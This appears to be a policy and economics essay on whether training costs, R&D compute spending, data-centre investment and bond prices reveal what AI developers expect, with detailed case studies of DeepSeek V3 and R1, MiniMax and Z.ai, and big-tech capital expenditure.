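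Only someone with the power to demand spending figures can use them to flag the models that matter most in 2026. A government could require developers to report the figures before a training run begins. Forecasters and journalists have to rely on estimates based on hardware, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* could estimate GPT-4's cost this way only because enough information about its training had become public.

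### Failures nobody heard of

Every model in the table is famous, so the table may overstate how often expensive training runs lead to wide release. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* draws on a database of notable models, and Epoch AI's earlier study likewise covers only notable, publicly known systems. Neither would include a $200 million run that a company kept secret because it disliked the result.

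Counting only publicly known runs could greatly overstate the success rate. Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers have carried out 20 training runs costing more than $100 million each. The public knows of 12, and 9 of those produced powerful, widely used models, a success rate of 75%. If the other 8 failed and were never announced, the true rate is 9 in 20, or 45%. Nobody knows how many failed runs have actually gone unannounced, so the observed rate can't be corrected for them.

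The public knows about Behemoth because Meta announced it before it was finished, and about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI shelved it so close to launch. Companies can hide other disappointing models by renaming them. If GPT-4.5 did begin as an attempt at GPT-5, OpenAI gave a failed flagship a lower number and released it as a respectable intermediate model.

To allow for some of the hidden spending, the cost researchers assumed that total compute for the four models they studied closely was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. That range covers experiments and failed attempts on the way to a released model, but not projects that released nothing. Across a whole company, the hidden spending is large. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, based on press accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or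 serving users. If GPT-4.5 cost $200–500 million, it would account for only 4–10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute that year.

The missing failures weaken the claim about results more than the claim about expectations, because even an abandoned run is evidence that its developer had high hopes. Leaving out failures makes such hopes seem more likely to come true than they are, and so overstates the share of flagged projects that would turn out to matter. If developers had to register large runs before starting them, the government would have a record of every run, including those that failed.

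## DeepSeek's reported training cost and the spending it left out

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. The next month it released R1, a reasoning model that was built on V3 and nearly matched OpenAI's best. A regulator looking for large training budgets would have missed both. DeepSeek has become the best-known apparent example of a spending test failing to identify a powerful system. How badly the test failed depends on what the $5.576 million covers.

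### What DeepSeek counted

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which compute as fast as the H100 but exchange data more slowly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost by multiplying the number of chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek did not report R1's training cost when it released the model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the cost in its supplement that September, and a later version of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks it down.

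| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

R1-Zero was an intermediate model. To train it, DeepSeek had the base version of V3 attempt problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and science, and reinforced whatever led to correct answers. After 198 hours on 512 chips, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used its output to help prepare training data for a more polished model, R1.

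DeepSeek disclosed that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one component at a time to see what it contributes. It also priced V3's post-training at only $10,000, although much of the data for that stage came from an internal version of R1 and from specialist models trained to produce it. The published R1-Zero run took twenty times as many chip-hours as V3's post-training, so the $10,000 almost certainly doesn't include training those models. The R1 figure omits the cost of trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model and of the people who rewrote and checked training examples.

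The arithmetic supports the low reported cost of the main run, which many people doubted. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* applies the six-operations rule to the 37 billion active parameters and gets about 3×10^24 FLOP. To do that much computation in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have to run at about 35% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers. That rate is ordinary, and DeepSeek did much of the work with faster 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI called DeepSeek's figures "if anything high" for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

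These checks make the cost of the run credible, but they don't show how much DeepSeek spent before it. The fair comparison is with the rental cost of other final runs. By that measure, V3 cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-4, which was nearly two years older and cost roughly $80 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with a closer contemporary, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours, eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3, and performed about as well as V3 or worse.

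### How capable the models were, and how many people used them

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading commercial models of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, V3 scored 59.1%, between GPT-4o at 49.9% and Claude at 65.0%. R1 scored 71.5% on the same questions, compared with 75.7% for OpenAI's o1. On the AIME, a math exam, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. R1 was much weaker than o1 at recalling facts, scoring 30.1% on SimpleQA to o1's 47.0%.

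DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China. Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model after the site adjusted for differences in style.

TechSpot reported that DeepSeek's model topped Apple's App Store charts, and that claims about its low cost had cut Nvidia's market value by a record $600 billion in a day. App rankings reflect downloads more than lasting use, but they also exclude anyone who downloaded R1 itself under its permissive licence and ran it privately.

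Separately, DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's. It acknowledged that users could trick the model into producing plans for making explosives, and that anyone could retrain an openly released model to weaken its safeguards.

V3 and R1 were powerful and widely used, but neither came near the EU's compute threshold or the cost threshold in California's bill. V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP, and R1's extra training added little to it. The reported cost of both models together was about 6% of California's $100 million.

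### The chips DeepSeek already had

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with more chips on order. It put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* put the whole fleet at 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes weaker versions made for China. These are outsiders' estimates, and they vary. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* gives about $1.3 billion for servers and more than $500 million for the chips.

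The $1.6 billion estimate is compatible with the $5.6 million figure, because the first is the price of a fleet of chips and the second is the price of using a small part of it for two months. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, they could supply 438 million chip-hours a year, and training V3 would account for 0.6% of that. With only 20,000 chips, it would account for 1.6%. Tom's Hardware nevertheless took the estimate to undermine the idea that DeepSeek had made AI training dramatically cheaper.

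The chip fleet is better evidence of what DeepSeek expected to achieve than the training run is, because a company doesn't buy chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars to train one $5.6 million model. The evidence is still imperfect, since SemiAnalysis believed that High-Flyer shared the chips and used them for trading.

DeepSeek would probably have spent more if it could. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming bans on shipping advanced chips to China. When export controls stop a developer from buying what it wants, its spending may greatly understate its ambitions.

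### What share of research spending goes to final runs

DeepSeek has not published what it spent on experiments, but two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have disclosed enough to allow an estimate. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents gave their spending on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares that spending with the estimated cost of the models the companies released, and sets the results beside Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

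| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| R&D compute per $1 of final runs | $10.40 | $4.40 | $8.10 |

The companies did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took each model's training FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars with the usual cost formula. They assumed chips reached 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training and cost $1.50–3.00 an hour. They counted models released up to a quarter after the spending period, because companies pay for training some months before a release.

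Those two ranges alone can move the cost of 10^24 FLOP from about $1.2 million, at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, to about $5.6 million, at 15% and $3.00. Denain and Wu therefore ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Within each draw they used the same utilisation and price for every model, because they judged that these depend mostly on the market and the period. As a result, errors don't cancel out between models, and the final ranges stay wide.

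The MiniMax figure is the least certain of the three. Much of it comes from one video-generating model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The upper figure would be 36% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. That is probably too low, because it removes Hailuo's final training runs but still counts the experiments that led to them in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing services bought from other companies but not its own hardware.

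The study also gives inconsistent figures for utilisation during reinforcement learning: 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric mean of the first range is 10% and that of the second is about 3%, which changes the estimated cost of that stage threefold.

The shares also measure spending, and would be different if measured in FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between runs. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the money would perform about 18% of the operations. A regulator who counted every operation in a project would therefore find a smaller gap between the final run and the whole project than one who counted dollars.

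Three companies are too few to establish a normal share, but final runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at all three, even though OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax. If V3 and R1 accounted for between 9.6% and 22.6% of the R&D compute spending behind them, DeepSeek's full spending would be roughly $26–61 million. DeepSeek's share could easily lie outside that range. But even $61 million is well below the $100 million threshold, so DeepSeek might have stayed under it even with its experiments included.

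### Why a follower can spend less

A company at the frontier pays to try many ideas that fail. A later entrant can skip most of them because the successful ideas have spread through papers, rumours and the behaviour of finished models, and sometimes it only needs to know that something can be done.

Mixture-of-experts is one published method that saves money. Researchers had described it years before DeepSeek refined it in its V2 model and then used it in V3. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters on every token, its training would have taken 18 times as much compute. DeepSeek found a cheaper way to train a very large model and published the details for others to copy. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* points out that DeepSeek did not escape the scaling laws by doing this.

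A follower can save even more by starting from an openly released model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several such projects, including DeepScaleR, which improved one of DeepSeek's small models with reinforcement learning for about $4,500. The reinforcement learning that turned a larger existing MiniMax model into MiniMax-M1 cost $530,000 and used 512 chips for three weeks, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Neither sum includes the cost of training the original model.

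The third saving comes from distillation, in which a developer collects many answers from a strong "teacher" model, often with the reasoning written out, and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The student does not have to discover by trial and error which kinds of reasoning work. In DeepSeek's test on its older V2.5 model, training on data from its reasoning models raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6% to 83.2%, and on a programming test from 31.1% to 37.4%.

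Some distillation is unplanned. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The company denies deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pre-training. Denain and Wu mention a case that looks more deliberate, in which Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

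If followers need fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to draw a conclusion from so few cases. But the prediction only covers how a company divides its spending, and Z.ai could be saving a great deal while dividing its budget about the way OpenAI does.

### A model that cost $1,000 or $1 billion

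Distillation makes it hard to say what a model cost, because several companies may have paid for parts of it. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. DeepSeek made this model by training Meta's openly released Llama 70B on answers generated with DeepSeek's own reasoning models. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but they think the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all of the research and development that Meta and DeepSeek put into the models behind it.

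The lower figure, $1,000, is probably too low. It is based on an assumption of about a million reasoning traces, and at $2 a chip-hour and 35% utilisation, it would cover a single pass over traces of about 1,500 tokens each. DeepSeek used 804,745 examples that averaged 5,355 tokens and trained on them two or three times, which takes 3.6×10^21 to 5.4×10^21 FLOP and costs about $6,000–9,000.

| Costs included for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Total |
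|---|---|
| Final training run only | $6,000–9,000 (under $1,000 according to Appenzeller and Perault) |
| Plus R1-Zero, R1 and their training data | about $300,000 |
| Plus V3's training run | about $5.9 million |
| Plus all related research at DeepSeek and Meta | near $1 billion (Appenzeller and Perault) |

Appenzeller and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would gain if lawmakers accepted their article's argument that startups should be exempt from rules meant for large companies. They give no breakdown for the $1 billion, so readers can't check it. Their claim that as much as 90% of development costs come before the final run is also the firm's own estimate, but it is close to what Denain and Wu found for OpenAI and Z.ai.

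The central problem they raise is real, whatever their motives. If one company spends $10 million refining a model that another spent $40 million pre-training, a law has to specify whether the first company's model cost $10 million or $50 million. Counting the full $50 million could push a startup over a threshold because of money it never had, while counting only the $10 million could make a strong model look very cheap. They conclude that lawmakers should use revenue instead of training costs, but a less drastic response is to specify which costs count.

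### What Casper and colleagues would count

Casper and colleagues recommend counting computation across the whole project, which adds three things beyond the final run: operations the model could in theory have done without, such as multiplications by zero; work that feeds into training, including preparing data and training a teacher model; and versions a developer trains and then discards when it picks the best of several. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had recommended counting only the end-to-end training run and leaving out discarded versions, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole.

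They would also leave out some large items. Staff and hardware purchases don't count as development under their definition, so DeepSeek's $1.6 billion of servers would not be included. Developers could exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold wouldn't discourage that work. Developers also wouldn't have to count the cost of open resources they got free from others. The reasoning is that anyone can use these resources and their true cost is often impossible to trace.

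These rules give a workable answer for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They exclude Meta's spending on Llama, because DeepSeek got the model free. They include V3 and R1, which are DeepSeek's own work, and the experiments behind them. The total is $5.9 million plus the cost of those experiments, far below $1 billion. This greatly weakens Appenzeller and Perault's objection, since a startup would not have to count Meta's spending as its own.

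When Casper and colleagues criticised DeepSeek for leaving out the cost of V3's teacher model, DeepSeek had not yet published R1's costs. It later put the cost of R1 and R1-Zero at $294,000, about 5% of V3's reported cost, which suggests that the teacher was a minor omission. This is only a rough guide, because DeepSeek has never published the cost of the internal R1 version that it used to train V3. But if V3's true cost was several times higher than reported, the omitted experiments are a more likely reason than the teacher.

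The exemption for free resources would let two companies report very different costs for much the same model. Suppose a startup downloads R1, generates 800,000 answers at about the cost DeepSeek reported for its own training data, and uses them to train Llama 70B. Its computing bill would be under $20,000, and the proposed rules would count that as the model's full cost. DeepSeek would have to report at least $5.9 million. Both figures correctly measure what each company committed, but neither is a useful guide to what the models can do.

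Buying answers from a closed teacher model has a similar effect. Casper and colleagues would count the purchase, but its price has little to do with the cost of training the teacher. At a hypothetical 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, 13 million exchanges would cost $390,000, even if the teacher had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Shared research costs are even harder to assign to particular models. A company might spend $80 million directly on each of three models and $60 million on experiments that help all of them. If it splits the cost of the experiments equally, each model costs $100 million. If it charges the full $60 million to the first model, that model costs $140 million and the other two cost $80 million each. Under a $100 million threshold, this choice could determine whether two of the three models face any duties. Casper and colleagues accept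 that some grey areas will remain. Auditors reading the itemised reports could catch a false entry, but they would still need a rule for dividing the $60 million.

### Intent is easier to find than followers

A company's yearly R&D compute spending is the best of these measures for judging what it expects to achieve. It includes experiments, which a company has little reason to fund unless it hopes to build something better, and it avoids the need to divide shared research between models. Hardware purchases come earlier, but the hardware may be used to serve customers as well as for research and, in DeepSeek's case, for trading. The cost of a single final run is the weakest evidence of intent, since it can be a tenth or less of the company's spending.

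The final run's cost is also the measure most likely to miss a capable developer that follows the leaders. Spending on R&D compute works better if the threshold is low enough. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but missed MiniMax and Z.ai, while $100 million would have covered all three. No practical threshold would cover the startup with a $20,000 bill, and a government could find that startup's model only by testing it or by monitoring how widely people use it.

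Followers depend on another developer having spent the money first. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, about four months before DeepSeek offered a comparable model as a free download. A regulator that had flagged OpenAI for its spending and tested o1 would have known during those months what kind of model to expect from others.

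## Data-centre investment as evidence of what developers expect

A developer has to reserve or build a data centre a year or two before it can train anything there. Forecasters can therefore learn something about its expectations well before a final training run begins by looking at capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips). Listed companies report this spending every quarter, which makes it much easier to find than the cost of a single model. But a data centre has many uses besides training frontier models, and a company may build one for reasons that have little to do with how powerful it expects its next model to be.

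### Spent, contracted and announced

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend a combined $725 billion or so that year. As of the end of October, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the year's total at $720–740 billion. He counted over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the quarter. The figures differ because Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases. The table uses his figures, except for Microsoft's quarterly spending, which comes from Finance.ua.

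| | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Companies have promised far more than they have spent. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not started. It had also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it would pay only if those companies defaulted. The purchase commitments alone are more than four times Alphabet's planned capital expenditure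 for 2026, though they extend past 2031 and include video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity.

OpenAI's figures are mostly plans. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, Hess (2026) reported a higher figure in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, and a company presentation that month put the planned spending at $856 billion. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the last figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

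OpenAI has signed contracts for much of this. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that its disclosed deals would cost $614 billion by 2030 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). They include roughly $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, mostly over five to eight years. OpenAI incurs the costs as suppliers deliver capacity, so delays or cancellations would reduce the total. If the categories match, no disclosed contract covers about $240 billion of the $856 billion.

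Adding OpenAI's plan to the capital expenditure of the four big companies would count some computers twice. When Microsoft builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, the same computers appear in Microsoft's accounts as an investment and in OpenAI's plan as a future bill.

Money already spent is the best evidence of what a company believes, and a contract is nearly as good if getting out of it would be expensive. An announced target is weaker evidence because a company risks little by announcing one. OpenAI raised its target by more than 40% in five months and faced no penalty for having named the lower figure.

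### Training and inference share the same buildings

Companies don't report how much of their data-centre spending goes to training and how much to inference, and they may not know the split themselves when they order the chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained why on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, using simplified numbers. In his example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It expects to use half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the company moves the spare chips to research, and if demand is higher, research gets fewer chips.

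The share of a company's compute that goes to training can rise because the company has become more ambitious or because its products are selling badly. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether customers were waiting to use the chips. Anthropic's share-sale filing suggests that about two-thirds of its compute went to research and its own use, but it doesn't show whether customers were waiting for that capacity.

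On Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call, management said that compute went first to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any task people can) and then to Search, YouTube and the cloud business, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Meanwhile, Alphabet was renting expensive capacity from other companies to meet demand from large customers. This is fairly good evidence that its managers value frontier research highly, since they gave it chips that customers would have paid for. But the order of priority doesn't show how many chips the researchers received.

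### The break-even belief

If a company invests only when p × V, the chance of success times the payoff, is at least the cost I, then it needs:

p ≥ I ÷ V

If I is $10 billion and V is $50 billion, the investment makes sense at a 20% chance of success or better.

Rivalry lowers the bar. Suppose that the technology works, the company has stayed out, and competitors take business worth L from it. Staying out then has an average cost of p × L, so the company should invest if:

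p × V − I ≥ −p × L, or p ≥ I ÷ (V + L)

If L is also $50 billion, the required chance falls to 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. A company half as confident can then justify spending the same $10 billion, so an outsider who ignored the rivalry would think the company twice as confident as it is.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was a greater risk for Meta if superintelligence arrived early. Both men were defending their budgets, and neither gave a probability for the risks he described.

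Alphabet has an existing business to lose. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Google added more AI to its search engine to keep up with chatbots, and that the addition was popular but made search less profitable. In the third quarter, Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest rate in five quarters.

Pichai also said in 2024 that Alphabet could use the infrastructure for other things if it had overbuilt. That option lowers the break-even belief. If the company could still get R dollars of use from the assets after a failure, the condition becomes p ≥ (I − R) ÷ (V + L − R). With R at $5 billion, the required chance in the example drops from 10% to about 5%. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last about six years and data centres seven to 40 years. The compute used in a failed training run cannot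 be reused, so a billion dollars spent on training is better evidence of high expectations than a billion dollars spent on buildings and chips.

These formulas assume that a company that invests will get the payoff if the technology works, which is too optimistic when several companies are competing for the same customers. If two equally matched firms invest, but only one can win V and the other suffers the full loss L, each firm's chance of winning is halved. The required belief, ignoring resale, then goes back up from 10% to 20%. Whether rivalry lowers the required belief on balance depends on how many firms the market can support. Amodei expects three or four, as in cloud computing, and in that case fear of missing out probably matters more than the risk of investing and losing.

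### Why a confident company may spend less

On the podcast, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel he was at least 95% sure that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years, and put the odds of it arriving within one to three years at about even. Patel asked why, then, Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could get.

Amodei answered that he was much less sure when the revenue would come. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company would have to order compute for 2027 before knowing whether the growth would continue. If it committed to $1 trillion a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that would save it from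 bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would reach $100 billion.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the usual inference. A company worth $400 billion is choosing between a large and a modest order for compute. The large order adds $300 billion to the company's value if revenue arrives on time, but the company loses its entire value if revenue is a year late. The modest order adds $100 billion if revenue is on time and $50 billion if it is late. With a 60% chance of on-time revenue, the large order adds an average of 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 400, or $20 billion, and the modest order adds an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50, or $80 billion. The company should therefore place the modest order even if it is certain that the revenue will come eventually. The large order becomes the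 better choice only if the chance of on-time revenue is above about 69%.

A richer company with the same beliefs could spend much more, because a year's delay wouldn't ruin it. Alphabet ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Differences in how much developers invest therefore partly reflect how much each can afford to lose, as well as how confident each is.

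Patel objected that Anthropic's caution would also suit someone who thought that trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei said this wasn't his view, and that he found it hard to see the industry not earning trillions before 2030. He had some reason to present lower spending as prudence, since Anthropic was then spending somewhat less than some competitors. The bankruptcy argument doesn't depend on his sincerity, but it does mean that an outsider can't tell from spending alone whether Anthropic is being prudent, as Amodei said, or expects the value to arrive later, as Patel suggested it might.

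### Four explanations

Demand for existing products explains a large part of the investment. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, and Amazon's AWS grew 39% to $46 billion. Their combined quarterly revenue was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of $157 billion at an annual rate.

About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest went on data centres. If the other companies buy the same mix and the data centres last 20 years, the $410 billion invested in 2025 loses roughly $52 billion of value a year, and the $730 billion planned for 2026 will lose roughly $92 billion a year. The extra cloud revenue comfortably exceeds the first figure and would exceed the second, although it also has to pay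 for electricity, staff and a return to investors. Meta has no comparable cloud business and has to recover its spending elsewhere. Still, a cloud company could justify much of this investment by expecting recent growth to continue for a few years, without expecting anything economists would call transformative.

Alphabet gave customer demand as a main reason for its 2026 budget in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, when its cloud business had a backlog of $240 billion in signed orders. By September its total revenue backlog was $567.7 billion. But some cloud customers are AI developers who are themselves spending based on what they expect. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon come to about $388 billion, which it can't pay out of its current sales. Microsoft can count its contract as customer demand, but the size of the order reflects OpenAI's expectations.

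CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says that OpenAI's July presentation forecast revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, with a five-year total of $840 billion. Its $856 billion compute plan would cost more than all of that revenue, even before salaries. Few companies would plan this way unless they expected much better products than they have now. Yet $350 billion is less than Alphabet's current annual revenue rate of about $510 billion, so the forecast describes a very large company in an economy much like today's. The plan doesn't require OpenAI to expect more than it tells investors, though it may privately do so.

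The cloud companies say even less about transformative systems when they explain their budgets. Fitzgerald's count of mentions of "superintelligence" on earnings calls was zero for Amazon and Alphabet in October 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" while defending the company's spending, but he was talking about the growth of AWS, which he thinks could become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years. Executives choose their words for shareholders, so their silence is weak evidence of what they expect. Together with Alphabet's decision to give AGI research first priority for chips, it suggests that the companies hold several expectations at once and fund work on them from the same budget.

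Fear of being left behind is hard to separate from high expectations, because the loss L in the break-even formula matters only if the company thinks there is some chance that the technology will work. A company with this fear can justify a large budget even if it thinks that chance is small. When Amodei questioned whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year was much better than buying $300 billion, Patel answered that it was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but noted that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

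Overinvestment is a different kind of explanation because it concerns whether the companies are right. A company can sincerely expect transformative AI and still buy too many chips. Some financial evidence points to overinvestment. Finance.ua reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of -$45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with $36.4 billion a year earlier. The four big companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that big cloud companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and spend about $163 billion more than they take in.

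Insiders have raised doubts too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that companies would overbuild, because everybody had heard that they needed more power and compute and would race to get it. Amodei said he had the impression that some companies had "not written down the spreadsheet" and were doing things because they sounded cool. He was talking about rivals, and he gave no names or figures. If he is right about any of them, their spending is weak evidence of what they expect, because they haven't worked it out.

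The fall in share prices is poor evidence of overinvestment on its own, because Alphabet's results also included slower advertising growth and an $8.7 billion loss on investments in other companies, including SpaceX. Negative cash flow is normal for a company building ahead of demand, and would look much the same whether the investment later succeeded or failed.

### What bond prices suggest about investors' beliefs

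Bond investors as a group have less of a stake in AI than the companies that build data centres, and their trading sets interest rates that depend on how they expect the whole economy to grow. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

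In the standard model, the real interest rate is approximately:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

ρ is how much people discount the future out of impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is 0 and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%.

Chow and his co-authors define successful transformative AI as technology that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they find that higher real interest rates have been followed by higher growth, though they note that the data points aren't independent. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were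 badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same kind of evidence to argue that investors see little chance of AGI by 2043.

Low interest rates are evidence against investors being confident of rapid growth, but they are much weaker evidence about whether investors see a modest chance of it. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or be 2% for 20 years and then 30% for ten.

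| Chance investors give to the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The rate hardly moves at first because a bond is most valuable to people in the future where they are poorer, so that future has the most influence on the price. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years, with otherwise ordinary growth, would also add only about a third of a percentage point to the rate. In the earlier example, a 10% chance was enough to justify the data centre. Heavy investment and low long-term rates are therefore compatible even if companies and bondholders agree about the odds.

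Share prices are harder to interpret. As Chow and his co-authors explain, a boom would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. The risk of extinction would push prices down. Prices could therefore rise or fall overall, which is another reason not to treat the stock market's reaction in October 2026 as strong evidence.

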